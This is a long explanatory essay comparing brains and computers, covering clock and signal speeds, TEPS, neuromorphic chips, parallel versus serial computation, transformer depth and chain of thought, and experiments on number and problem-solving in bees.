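The ticks of a processor's clock set when it can begin its next steps. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), the processors in the ten most powerful supercomputers on the November 2026 list run at between 1.55 and 3.1 billion ticks a second. Luo puts the maximum for neurons at about 1,000 spikes a second, so these processors tick about 1.55 to 3.1 million times as fast as a neuron can spike.

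Luo's own factor of 10 million is larger because it uses a personal computer's total additions per second, which the computer reaches by doing several at once. Clock speed is a better measure of how fast a computer can take steps one after another, though a single addition may take more than one clock cycle.

Most neurons fire far below their maximum rate. AI Impacts assumes an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. Dividing a processor's clock rate by that average would be misleading, because a clock ticks whether or not the processor is doing useful work. Luo notes in Nautilus that some biological signals are faster than a spike crossing a chemical synapse. Some neurons connect electrically and need no chemical messenger, and events within a single dendrite can also take less than a millisecond.

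Clock speed is a poor guide to how much work a large machine does. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) ranks LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, first, and it kept that place in November. Its clock, at 1.55 billion ticks a second, is the slowest in the top ten. The processors in Alps, the tenth-placed system, tick twice as fast. LineShine leads because, like a brain, it works in parallel, with 13,789,440 cores (the parts of a processor that carry out instructions) running at once. It performed 2.198 × 10^18 arithmetic operations a second on the main benchmark, or about 100 for each core at each tick.

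Signals also travel faster in machines. The thickest nerve fibres, which have an insulating sheath, carry spikes at about 100 metres a second, while thin fibres without a sheath carry them at about one metre a second. Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second, two million times the speed of the fastest nerves.

Machines' lead in signal speed is close to their lead in clock speed, so signals travel nearly as far per step in a brain as in a machine. Light in an optical fibre goes about 13 centimetres in one tick of LineShine's clock. A signal in a thick nerve fibre goes 10 centimetres in the one millisecond that separates spikes in the fastest neurons. A brain is about that size, so a fast fibre can cross much of it in one or two of the neuron's steps. A supercomputer fills a hall, so its long-distance links are slower than a brain's relative to its working speed.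 A signal needs at least 250 nanoseconds to cross 50 metres, or almost 400 ticks of LineShine's clock, not counting delays in switches.

### What people and language models put out

Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

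One of Zheng and Meister's examples is a fast typist who writes 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second at five characters a word. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. They get similar results for other tasks, such as solving a Rubik's cube at speed. By contrast, they estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second. The figure of 10 bits a second covers the choices a person makes in such tasks, but leaves out much of the fine control that keeps a body balanced and moving.

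The same method works for a language model. A token of English averages about four characters, so it carries about four bits. A model that writes 1,000 tokens a second therefore produces about 4,000 bits a second, or 400 times as much as the typist. In May 2025, the chip company Cerebras reported that its specialised chips ran Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model at more than 2,500 tokens a second, about 1,000 times the typist's rate.

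Machines' speed advantage over humans is much smaller for finished output than for single components. Processor clocks run millions of times faster than a neuron can fire, but a language model writes hundreds or perhaps a thousand times faster than a person types. The advantage shrinks because each token takes a lot of computation, much of it in sequence. Signals pass through many layers, and the model has to finish one token before it can choose the next.

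### Counting signals that cross a network

A measure of connectivity should cover both the number of links and the number of signals that pass along them. Supercomputer engineers use such a measure, called TEPS, or traversed edges per second. An edge is a link between two points of a network, called nodes. The Graph500 benchmark builds a huge random network and picks 64 starting nodes. From each one, the computer visits all the neighbours, then all their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every node it can. TEPS is the number of edges the computer processes per second during this search.

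AI Impacts gives two main reasons to apply the measure to brains. First, long-distance messages in the brain travel almost entirely as spikes, so they are easier to count than the brain's calculations, which nobody knows how to define exactly. Second, communication seems to take substantial resources in both brains and computers. AI Impacts estimates that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy for communication, and points out that a computer with twice as many processors needs more than twice as many connections for them all to communicate quickly.

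The calculation multiplies the number of synapses by how often each one carries a spike:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes a second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The high end of the estimate is about 36 times the low end, mostly because the firing rates used span a factor of 20. Uncertainty about the number of synapses adds a factor of less than two. AI Impacts assumes that the average synapse carries signals as often as the average neuron fires. If neurons with many synapses fire more often than others, the true number is higher.

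In November 2014, the American supercomputer Sequoia held the machine record at about 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the bottom of the range for the brain. AI Impacts concluded that if communication was the main bottleneck, existing hardware could match a brain's performance or at least reach a thirtieth of it.

The record has risen since then. Fujitsu (2025) reports that its Fugaku supercomputer came first in June 2025 with 2.04 × 10^14 TEPS, using 152,064 nodes (separate computers within the machine). In November 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA took the record with 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS on 8,192 of its H100 chips in a Dallas data centre. That is about 17 times Sequoia's figure and almost two-thirds of the highest estimate for the brain. In mid-June 2026, the November 2025 list was still the latest one shown on Graph500's *Executive Committee* page.

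| | Nodes in the network | Edges or synapses | Edges or synapses per node | TEPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, November 2014 | 2.2 trillion | about 35 trillion | 16 | 23.8 trillion |
| Fugaku, June 2025 | 8.8 trillion | about 141 trillion | 16 | 204 trillion |
| NVIDIA's cluster, November 2025 | 2.2 trillion | 35 trillion | about 16 | 410 trillion |
| Human brain, AI Impacts' estimate | 0.1 trillion | 180 to 320 trillion | 1,800 to 3,200 | 18 to 640 trillion |

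The table's estimate for the brain rounds the number of neurons to 100 billion. Each edge has two ends, so a node in the benchmark touches 32 edges on average, and a neuron touches 3,600 to 6,400 synapses, counting both inputs and outputs. Whether each link is counted once or at both ends, the brain has more than 100 times as many links per node. NVIDIA's record network had many more nodes than a brain has neurons, but only between one-ninth and one-fifth as many links as a brain has synapses.

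AI Impacts argues that this difference matters little because a cluster of nodes can stand in for one node with more links. Ten nodes with ten links each have 100 link ends between them. Joining the ten in a chain uses 18 of these, which leaves 82 (AI Impacts says around 90) to connect to the rest of the network. By the same reasoning, about 167 benchmark nodes could stand in for one neuron with 5,000 links.

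This reply is sound for the total number of signals a machine can carry, which TEPS measures, but relaying signals takes time. A node with 32 links can reach 32 others in one step, about 1,000 in two and about 30,000 in three. A signal would take three steps to reach 5,000 targets, while a neuron reaches all of its targets with a single spike. A machine whose steps are a million times faster would still be faster despite the extra steps, provided that the signals do not delay each other.

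They often do slow each other down in large machines. On the June 2025 Graph500 list, a single Chinese computer with 64 cores scored 1.8 trillion TEPS, or about 29 billion per core, on a network of 67 million nodes, about as many as a mouse has neurons. Fugaku, on a much larger network, scored about 28 million per core, roughly a thousand times fewer. The two machines use different processors and software, but the size of the network probably explains much of the gap. The smaller network fits in one computer's memory, while Fugaku had to pass messages among more than 150,000 computers.

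The amount of arithmetic a machine can do poorly predicts its Graph500 score. Fugaku led the Graph500 in June 2025, although it was only seventh on the TOP500, which ranks machines by arithmetic. Frontier, one of the most powerful machines in the world for arithmetic, scored only 29.7 trillion TEPS on the Graph500, about 25% more than Sequoia had in 2014. Similarly, on HPCG, a benchmark in which moving data takes up much more of the time, LineShine does about a hundredth as much arithmetic per second as on the main benchmark.

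The TEPS benchmark tests something much narrower than how fast a system can "think" and connect pieces of information, which is how NVIDIA describes it. The computer only has to mark which nodes it has reached, and it needs to use each edge no more than a few times. In a brain, the effect of a spike depends on the strength of the synapse and on what else arrives at about the same time, and the synapse may then change. AI Impacts assumes that crossing an edge can replace a spike, and one of its authors expects the difference in information to be less than a factor of two. That may be right about the message, but it leaves out the receiving neuron's processing of the message, which the work on pyramidal cells suggests can be considerable.

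The largest machines can already send about as many signals across a network each second as a brain does. This match in TEPS is good evidence against one version of the claim that machines lack connections. It does little to show whether they could run a brain-like network at full speed, and it doesn't show whether they would have the right network to run.

### Chips built like brains

Neuromorphic chips are built from units that resemble neurons, most of which send brief spikes to one another. Their designers set out to copy the brain's many connections, so the number of connections they achieve helps show whether machines have few connections by design or because of a technical limit.

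Paul Merolla and colleagues (2014) at IBM described a chip called TrueNorth in *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit*. It has a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Each neuron has 256 synapses because the chip is divided into 4,096 small blocks, each with 256 input lines that cross 256 neurons. Each crossing can hold a synapse. Doubling both the inputs and the neurons in a block would quadruple the number of crossings, so dense wiring quickly takes up space on a flat chip.

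Intel's Hala Point, announced in April 2024, joins 1,152 such chips into one machine. It has up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or about 111 synapses per neuron. That ratio is close to the hundred connections per unit that Wilczek gave for semiconductors in 2019. A person has 1,400 to 2,500 times as many synapses in total. The units in these machines are much closer to the integrate-and-fire neuron, which one artificial unit can imitate, than to a pyramidal cell.

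These numbers are low because the chips have limited memory for synapses and limited room on their shared wires, not because they have too few wires. A neuron needs a separate branch to reach each of its targets, but when a unit in TrueNorth or Hala Point fires, the chip sends a short message with an address over wires that many units share. These wires are so much faster than nerve fibres that one wire can carry the signals of thousands of neurons in turn. Designers can decide how to divide up the memory and the room on the wires.

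BrainScaleS, a machine that Johannes Schemmel and colleagues at Heidelberg University described in *A wafer-scale neuromorphic hardware system* (2010), lets users choose between more neurons and more synapses per neuron. Each of its chips has 512 neuron circuits with about 220 synapses each, and users can join circuits to make larger neurons. In the extreme case, a chip has only eight neurons, each with about 14,000 synapses, more than the average human neuron has. The machine's neurons typically run about 10,000 times faster than those in the nervous systems it imitates.

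An engineer can therefore give an artificial neuron as many connections as a biological one. Doing so for billions of neurons at once is difficult, and speed is one thing designers can sacrifice to achieve it. Intel says that Hala Point can run 20 times faster than a human brain with all its neurons in use, and up to 200 times faster with fewer.

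## What the theory of computation says about trading connections for speed

A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing in turn what the parallel machine does all at once. To imitate a brain, a program keeps one list of the neurons and another of the synapses. It goes through the synapses one by one, works out what each passes on, and adds it to the receiving neuron's total. At the end of the list it works out which neurons fire, then starts again. The result is the same as if all the neurons had worked together. The serial machine needs many more steps, because one processor does the work of every synapse. It also saves no memory, because it still has to store every connection.

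### Imitating a brain one signal at a time

A human brain has roughly 10^14 synapses. If each carries one signal a second, and a program simulating the brain uses one operation per signal, the program needs 10^14 operations for each second of brain activity. A single processor core that performs 10^10 operations a second, Luo's figure for a personal computer, would take almost three hours to simulate that second, which is 10,000 times slower than the brain. If each synapse takes up one byte, enough to record 256 different strengths, the program also needs 100 terabytes of memory.

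A fruit fly has about 5 × 10^7 synapses. On the same assumptions, these fit in 50 megabytes, and the core can simulate the fly's brain 200 times faster than real time, though it is far too slow to simulate a human brain in real time.

These results depend heavily on how the program treats time. A neuron's electric charge builds up and leaks away continuously, and two signals reinforce each other only if they arrive at nearly the same time. Programs therefore usually divide time into short steps and update every neuron at each step, and some also update every synapse.

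| What the program does | Human brain on one core | Fruit fly on one core |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per signal | 10,000 times slower than life | 200 times faster |
| The same, plus one operation per neuron every millisecond | about 19,000 times slower | about 53 times faster |
| One operation per synapse every millisecond | 10 million times slower | 5 times slower |
| One operation per synapse every tenth of a millisecond | 100 million times slower | 50 times slower |

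From the top row to the bottom, the fly slows down by a factor of 10,000, although its wiring and the computer stay the same. More realistic neurons would take even more computation, since one operation is very little for a cell that Beniaguev and colleagues needed 896 artificial units to imitate.

One byte per synapse is also too little, because it records a synapse's strength but not where the synapse leads. The address of one of the person's 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, and the address of one of the fly's 139,000 takes 18. Adding them raises the memory to about 560 terabytes for the person and 160 megabytes for the fly, most of it for addresses. A program can leave the addresses out if the network is regular, as when every unit in one layer links to every unit in the next. It could also compute each link when needed if a short rule generated them all. But experience shapes a brain's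 synapses, so no short rule is likely to reproduce them.

Programmers ran into these difficulties early. In *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) described a simulator that stored every unit and link separately and ran a separate piece of code for each. Setting up a large network could take hours. They also noted that electronic switches were a million times faster than neurons, but that a component on an ordinary chip rarely sent its signal to more than six others. They considered the shortage of connections by far the more serious problem. The argument Wilczek made in his 2019 talk therefore dates back at least to 1987.

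Vinge mentioned, as a far-fetched possibility, that a machine with less powerful hardware than a brain might match a human mind if its makers let it be "literally slow". The calculation supports him on processing power but not on memory, because a slow imitation needs as much memory as a fast one.

### Width, depth and Brent's bound

Adding more cores speeds the imitation up, but only to a point. Width is the number of operations that a computation does at once, and depth is the number that it must do in sequence because each one needs the result of the one before. Let *W* be the total number of operations, *D* the depth and *p* the number of cores. One can sort the operations into *D* levels, so that each operation needs only results from earlier levels. A level with *w* operations takes *p* cores at most *w*/*p* + 1 steps, the extra step being for a last round in which some cores may have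 nothing to do. Adding up the levels gives

time on *p* cores ≤ *W*/*p* + *D*

No arrangement can take less time than *W*/*p* or *D*, so this is at most twice the best possible time. Computer scientists call it Brent's bound, after Richard Brent.

Simulating a second of human brain activity takes about 10^14 operations, but few of them have to run one after another. If the program divides the second into 1,000 steps of a millisecond, each step needs about 14 operations in a row: one to multiply the inputs by their weights, 12 rounds of adding in pairs to combine some 3,000 inputs, and one to apply the threshold. The whole simulation therefore has a depth, or longest chain of sequential operations, of about 14,000. A million cores would do 10^8 operations each and finish in about a hundredth of a second, 100 times faster than the brain. The depth would add only about a microsecond. This estimate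 leaves out the time messages take to travel between cores, which limits real supercomputers.

It is not always obvious how much depth a calculation needs. Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, showed that *p* processors can evaluate any formula with *n* numbers in 4 log₂*n* + 10(*n* − 1)/*p* steps, however deeply its brackets are nested, even though the usual method is to work outwards from the innermost pair one step at a time. For a million numbers, that is about 10,080 steps with a thousand processors and about 90 with a million.

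### Problems that seem to need many steps

Most computer scientists believe that some efficiently solvable problems have no highly parallel solution, but nobody has proved it. A problem is efficiently solvable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A solution is highly parallel if its width also grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, but its depth grows only like a power of log *n*. For an input of a million items, log₂*n* is about 20, so a depth of (log₂*n*)² would be about 400.

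The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of the last gate in a diagram of logic gates, given a string of zeros and ones as input. Going through the gates in order is easy, but nobody knows how to skip ahead. Brent's method works for formulas, where each intermediate result feeds into one later operation, but it does not carry over to circuits, where one gate's output may feed many others. A simple program can turn any efficiently solvable problem into a circuit value problem, so a highly parallel method for circuits would give one for every efficiently solvable problem. Problems with this property are called P-complete. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo wrote in *Limits to Parallel Computation* (1995) that all of them appear to lack highly parallel solutions.

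Another, indirect reason to believe the conjecture comes from the parallel computation thesis, which Bruda (2023) sets out in lecture notes. Under this thesis, the time a reasonable parallel machine needs corresponds, up to a fixed power, to the memory a serial machine needs. If a P-complete problem had a highly parallel solution, a serial machine could therefore solve it with working memory that grew only like a power of log *n*, which seems unlikely.

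*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial problems. In many easy puzzles, the blanks can be filled in independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others. Several easy puzzles might take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

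Rule 110 is a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine a cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. Each cell thus has only three inputs, yet with a suitable starting row the system can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. So sparse wiring doesn't limit what a system can compute given enough cells and steps, though it does limit how much the system gets done in each step. If the conjecture is right, no wide machine can greatly shorten the time needed to find a row many steps ahead.

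A wide machine can always avoid depth by looking the answer up in a table, but the table soon becomes too large to build. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that the table grows exponentially with the input. A question with 100 yes-or-no inputs would need 2^100 entries, more than 10^16 times the number of synapses in a human brain. The trade between connections and speed is therefore lopsided. Replacing connections with steps takes time proportional to the number of connections, while doing the reverse, by any known general method, doubles the number of connections needed for every extra bit of input.

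This reasoning applies to the hardest cases of a problem and to exact answers. Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may solve most of the cases that come up in practice, or get close enough. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives an example from another family of hard problems, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Finding the exact answer for a large number of cities is impractical in the worst case, yet programs have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the best possible.

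### The hundred-step rule

Luo's tennis player has time for at most a few hundred synaptic steps in a row. The hundred-step rule describes a similar limit on fast judgements. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second, which is enough time for only about a hundred neural steps of a few milliseconds each. According to Feldman and colleagues, the best AI programs for such tasks in 1987 took millions of steps and were much less general.

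Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, took the rule as evidence about how brains store knowledge. An ordinary computer keeps its knowledge in passive memory and fetches it one item at a time. Such a machine would be too slow by many orders of magnitude if it were built from neurons, so he concluded that a brain's knowledge must lie more directly in its connections. He also saw that there is a limit to how much a brain can do in parallel. Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain. Using one neuron for every pair of fibres to detect a line between two points would take about 10^12 neurons, more than the brain has.

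The philosopher Ron Mallon raises two objections to using the rule as an argument against conventional programs. First, the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. For example, printing a document takes the user one click but takes the computer a great many operations. Second, a program that manipulates symbols could also run in parallel. Both objections are fair, but a fast judgement still has time for only about a hundred successive neural steps, whatever a neuron does in each one.

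The rule covers only fast judgements. An hour of thinking allows about 720,000 neural steps of five milliseconds each. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) propose that the brain strings fast judgements together into slow serial programs, with massively parallel work inside each step. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about machine intelligence, lists serial depth as an advantage of machines for this reason. A processor core that performs 10^10 operations a second could take 720,000 steps in 72 microseconds, but each would be a single operation, whereas a neural step involves billions of cells.

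### Transformers and written steps

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also does many operations at once in few sequential steps. It passes the text through a fixed number of layers, and in each layer every token can draw on all the earlier ones. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) links this design to a limit on what the network can compute in one pass. Developers prefer transformers because thousands of processors can work on all the tokens of a training text at once. But any design that allows this probably has few sequential steps too, and therefore similar limits.

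According to Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one pass. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input, using logic gates and gates that switch on when most of their inputs are on. If standard conjectures hold, this rules out some simple-sounding tasks, such as telling whether one point can be reached from another in a network of one-way links. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the example of tracking a chessboard from a list of moves, which no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do for lists of every length.

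The limit gradually disappears as the model is allowed to write more intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and read them back before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that for an input of *n* tokens, about log *n* steps add very little, while about *n* steps let the model imitate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and switches between a fixed set of states. If the number of steps can grow like any fixed power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the efficiently solvable problems. They prove this by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's moves and looking back over its own text to find what is on the tape. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of written steps.

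Such proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. They also use idealised transformers, whose numbers become more precise as the text grows longer. Merrill and Sabharwal think the number of passes needed for the most general result would be impractical with a large model. But small trained networks behave much as the theory predicts. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), transformers had to combine a long series of moves, like following a ball under cups as someone swaps them. The transformers were right at every length with written steps, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps.

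A single pass can still be deep. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that a pass through Google's Gemma 3 27B has a depth of at most 11,662 simple operations at the maximum text length. By the same count, a person's quick judgement, taken as a hundred neural steps of 14 operations each, has a depth of 1,400. So the model may have several times more depth for one token than a person has for a quick judgement, at least if neurons are as simple as the calculation assumes. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the depth, but writing another token adds another full pass.

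Many tasks need less depth than they seem to. To tell whether a row of digits contains an odd number of 1s, a machine could go through the row and flip a switch at each 1, which takes as many steps as there are digits. It could also count all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), transformers often learn alternatives like this, which is partly why they do so well despite their limits.

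### Vinge's dog, with and without a notebook

Vinge gave his fast dog a thousand years to reach a human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in less than nine hours. The dog would get only those hours of new experience from the outside world, so it would need a virtual world that ran as fast as its mind. Vinge added that "we might see something different" if someone cleverly rewired the dog first.

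Bostrom later drew a related distinction in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster. A quality superintelligence does things that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans do things other animals cannot. Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, and the theory of serial and parallel work mostly supports this. A mind ten times faster than a person can do ten people's jobs in turn, but ten people cannot divide up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. The fast mind does, however, need enough memory to hold everything the ten people know between them.

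Whether speed can improve the quality of a mind's thinking depends on what else the mind has. Suppose first that the dog has only its own brain. A machine with 1,000 bits of memory cannot store the results of 1,001 coin tosses, however fast it runs. A dog's brain stores far more than that and changes as it learns, so the size of its memory alone doesn't rule out human insight. But running faster does not let the dog hold more in mind at once or learn in a new way. It would only learn sooner what an ordinary dog would learn from a thousand years of the same experience. The theory of computation doesn't settle how much that would be, but Vinge's doubt seems reasonable, since dogs show little sign of building on their discoveries over a lifetime.

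A dog that could write notes and reread them could, like Bostrom's poodles, serve as the processor of a Turing machine and in principle carry out any computation, including one that led to a human insight. Rule 110 shows how few rules that can take. But a dog that makes one error in every thousand steps has a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps correctly and less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through ten thousand. This is why Bostrom had the majority outvote a bored poodle. The dog would also need the right program, as the poodles did. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes a hypothetical ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, which might in a sense come to understand human civilisation. The understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant, and it is hard to see how the ant would have learned to use them.

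If the dog can also rewrite its own program, it gains less than one might expect in what it can compute, because its notes could already contain a new program for it to follow. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports a proof of the same point for language models. With a suitable program in its prompt and enough written steps, a transformer of fixed size can compute anything that a Turing machine can, with no change to its parameters. The dog does save time by rewriting its program, because it must find, read and carry out each written instruction, while a routine built into its wiring runs directly. The rewired dog in Vinge's aside has this advantage, but someone clever rewired it, and a dog working alone would first have to find a better design.

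Finding a design is a search, and speed helps with some searches much more than others. Suppose a mind becomes 10 million times faster. If its method takes *n*² steps for a problem of size *n*, it can now handle problems more than 3,000 times as large in the same time. If its only method is to try every possible program of *n* bits, the extra speed lets it search programs just 23 bits longer, because each added bit doubles the number of programs. A fast mind with a poor search method would therefore gain almost nothing in quality, while one that can tell which changes are promising and build on those that work could gain a great deal.

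## Experiments with insects, and what larger brains add

A bee has about a million neurons. It can use them many times by taking longer over a task, though it cannot make them work faster. Experiments with bees therefore show how much a small brain can do when it spreads its work over time.

### Honeybees and number

To test whether an animal has a sense of number, researchers usually train it to choose between pictures with different numbers of shapes. In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* (2018), Scarlett Howard and colleagues used pictures with one to six shapes, training some bees to choose the picture with more shapes and others the one with fewer. Inverse, a news site, reports that bees trained on "more" picked five shapes over two or three about 75% of the time, and bees trained on "fewer" were right about 68% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

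The researchers then added a blank card. Bees that had learned to choose fewer shapes tended to prefer it, as if zero came below one. Science News' *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals* points out that even small children have trouble with this. But *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons* (Vasas and Chittka, 2018) reports that the bees failed to choose the blank card over a card with two shapes.

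*Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* (Pahl, Si and Zhang, 2013) reviewed the work up to then and found that no insect had told apart quantities above four, although bees could apply what they had learned to new objects and new numbers. In *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* (2022), Giurfa, Marcout and colleagues trained honeybees on one number and tested them on others. The bees tended to go left for numbers smaller than the one they had trained on and right for larger ones, so the side they chose for a given number depended on their training.

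The main objection to such experiments is that cards with more shapes usually differ in other ways too. Their shapes have more total edge and spread over a wider area, and the cards have more changes between light and dark, which vision scientists call a higher spatial frequency.

In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) tested whether bees rely on these cues. They used pictures from Howard's study to train ten honeybees to choose the picture with more shapes and ten to choose the one with fewer. The bees took 41 choices on average to reach eight correct out of ten. When the researchers showed them a new kind of shape, the bees still followed the rule in 71% of their choices.

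The researchers then separated number from the other cues. In one test, every card had two shapes, but some cards had more edge, a wider spread and a higher spatial frequency. About two-thirds of the bees' choices followed these other cues. In another test, the cards with two shapes measured higher on these cues than the cards with three, and only 37% of choices followed number.

MaBouDi and colleagues also built a network of nine model neurons that learned the task from spatial frequency alone. Seven neurons responded to different levels of spatial frequency, one combined their signals into a decision, and one signalled reward during training. The network also ranked the blank card correctly. A blank card has no edges and no changes between light and dark, so it ranks lowest on these cues as well as on number.

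Howard and others replied. In *Stimuli that fit*, Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier analysis left out low spatial frequencies, the coarse patterns that bees' vision depends on. They recalculated the pictures' properties with these frequencies included and concluded that bees respond to number itself, not to spatial frequency.

This weakens the explanation behind the nine-neuron model. But it does not by itself explain why the bees in the 2021 tests chose against number when edge length and spread also favored the other choice. Bees may rely on easier cues when they can, and use number when those cues don't help. If so, whether an experiment finds that bees use number could depend on the pictures it shows them.

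### Strings, boxes and balls

Bumblebees can learn tasks unlike anything they do in the wild. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, they learned to pull a string to reach an artificial flower under a clear cover. Some bees worked this out alone, and the skill spread from trained bees to others. The researchers attributed this spread to association, in which an animal learns that one thing goes with another, such as a string with food. *Bumblebee social learning outcomes correlate with their flower-facing behaviour* gives the same explanation for many experiments on social learning.

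*Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* describes a box that bees could open in either of two ways. Bees learned the method that a trained bee used and kept to it. In two colonies without a trained bee, 13 bees still learned to open the box within 12 days.

Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) made the box harder to open in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. To reach the sugar solution, a bee had to push a red tab that turned the lid, but it first had to push a blue tab that blocked the red one, and it got no reward for this step. Three colonies with no trained bee had closed boxes for three hours a day, for a total of 36 hours in two colonies and 72 in the third, and no bee opened a box.

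Training a bee to open this box took about two days. The researchers had to put an extra reward under the blue tab and then gradually remove it, because bees would not push the tab otherwise. They then let each of 15 untrained bees forage beside a trained one, for at most 13.3 hours in total. Five learned to open the box, although nobody had rewarded them for pushing the tab.

All five bees that learned the task had followed trained bees that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees that followed a trained bee using two separate pushes learned it. A bee that walks close behind a squeezing bee makes almost the same movement and reaches the sugar soon afterwards, so association alone could explain its learning. Even so, the bees learned from others a skill that none had found alone. The experiment used too few bees to show that a lone bee cannot solve the task,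 and Bridges and colleagues accept that one in a million might.

In 2026 Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and colleagues reported that bumblebees could also solve a new problem without a teacher. WXXI News' *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026) compares their experiment with a classic one in which a chimpanzee stacked boxes to reach a banana. The bees first learned that a blue circle meant sugar. The researchers then put a blue circle on the ceiling of a chamber about an inch high, where a standing bee couldn't reach it and had no room to fly. Almost three-quarters of the bees rolled a small polystyrene ball under the circle and climbed onto it.

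Bumblebees like rolling balls, so some may have rolled this one for fun and ended up under the circle by luck. Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* describes two further experiments designed to rule this out. In one, the bees could not see the flower from where they started and had to push the ball through an opening to reach it. Of 22 bees, 16 succeeded. In the other, the bees saw a flower above one of two compartments before the researchers hid both, and 23 of 30 bees rolled the ball into the correct compartment.

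If all 30 bees had guessed, 23 or more would have been right only about once in 380 repeats of the experiment. But seven of the 23 tried the wrong side first, so only 16 of the 30 went straight to the correct side, about as many as expected from guessing. Because the result depends partly on bees that changed course, it is weaker evidence that the bees planned ahead than if all 23 had gone straight to the correct side.

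### Counting with four units

*Counting insects*, a review of number experiments, describes an influential model that estimates the number of items in a picture all at once. The model needs 530 units to handle up to five items. The review points out that 500 extra neurons would be hard to notice even in a fruit fly's brain.

Bees probably need fewer units to count, because they do not seem to take in a whole pattern at a glance. MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, found that bumblebees inspect the shapes one after another. Vasas and Chittka used this habit to reduce the counting network to four units.

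The "brightness" unit responds whenever the light changes, such as when the bee passes from white card to a black shape. It sends signals to two memory units, which each feed their output back into themselves, so their activity fades gradually. The "brightness memory" receives a signal strong enough that a single change brings it close to its maximum. The "counting memory" receives a weak signal, so each change raises it only a little and its level grows with the number of shapes the bee has crossed. The "evaluation" unit subtracts the counting memory from the brightness memory, so its output falls as the count rises.

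Some made-up numbers show how this can guide a choice. Suppose that the brightness memory stays at 1, that each shape adds 0.06 to the counting memory, and that nothing fades. After *n* shapes, the output is

1 − 0.06*n*

A bee can choose two shapes over four by leaving if the output drops below 0.8, about the threshold Vasas and Chittka used. On a card with two shapes the output ends at 0.88, and the bee lands. On a card with four it falls to 0.76, and the bee leaves. A blank card gives an output of 1, the highest possible value, so a bee that prefers high outputs will prefer the blank card without any concept of zero. To choose more shapes, the bee only has to reverse the rule.

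When Vasas and Chittka gave the model the views from a real bee's flight path, it correctly predicted where the bee landed and which cards it left. In the task with zero, the model made fewer mistakes when the two numbers were further apart, as bees do. It also chose zero over two, which real bees had failed to do. But nobody had recorded the bees' flights in that task, so Vasas and Chittka assumed an ideal path that crossed each shape exactly once.

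The model replaces hundreds of units that work at the same time with four that work repeatedly. It needs so few partly because it leaves some jobs to the rest of the brain, which has to steer the bee, keep track of the shapes it has visited and reset the count for each new card. Real neurons are also noisier than the model's units, and Vasas and Chittka think a real circuit might need tens of neurons. *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron* adds that Vasas and Chittka set the connections by hand, which leaves open how a bee could learn them.

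Memory limits how far a bee can replace connections with time. A bee's working memory fades within ten seconds, so during a long scan it loses the start of the count. The model therefore predicts that a bee will underestimate the number of shapes if something delays its scan. It also predicts that bees cannot learn to pick the middle one of three numbers, because the circuit scores each card separately and can only favor high or low scores.

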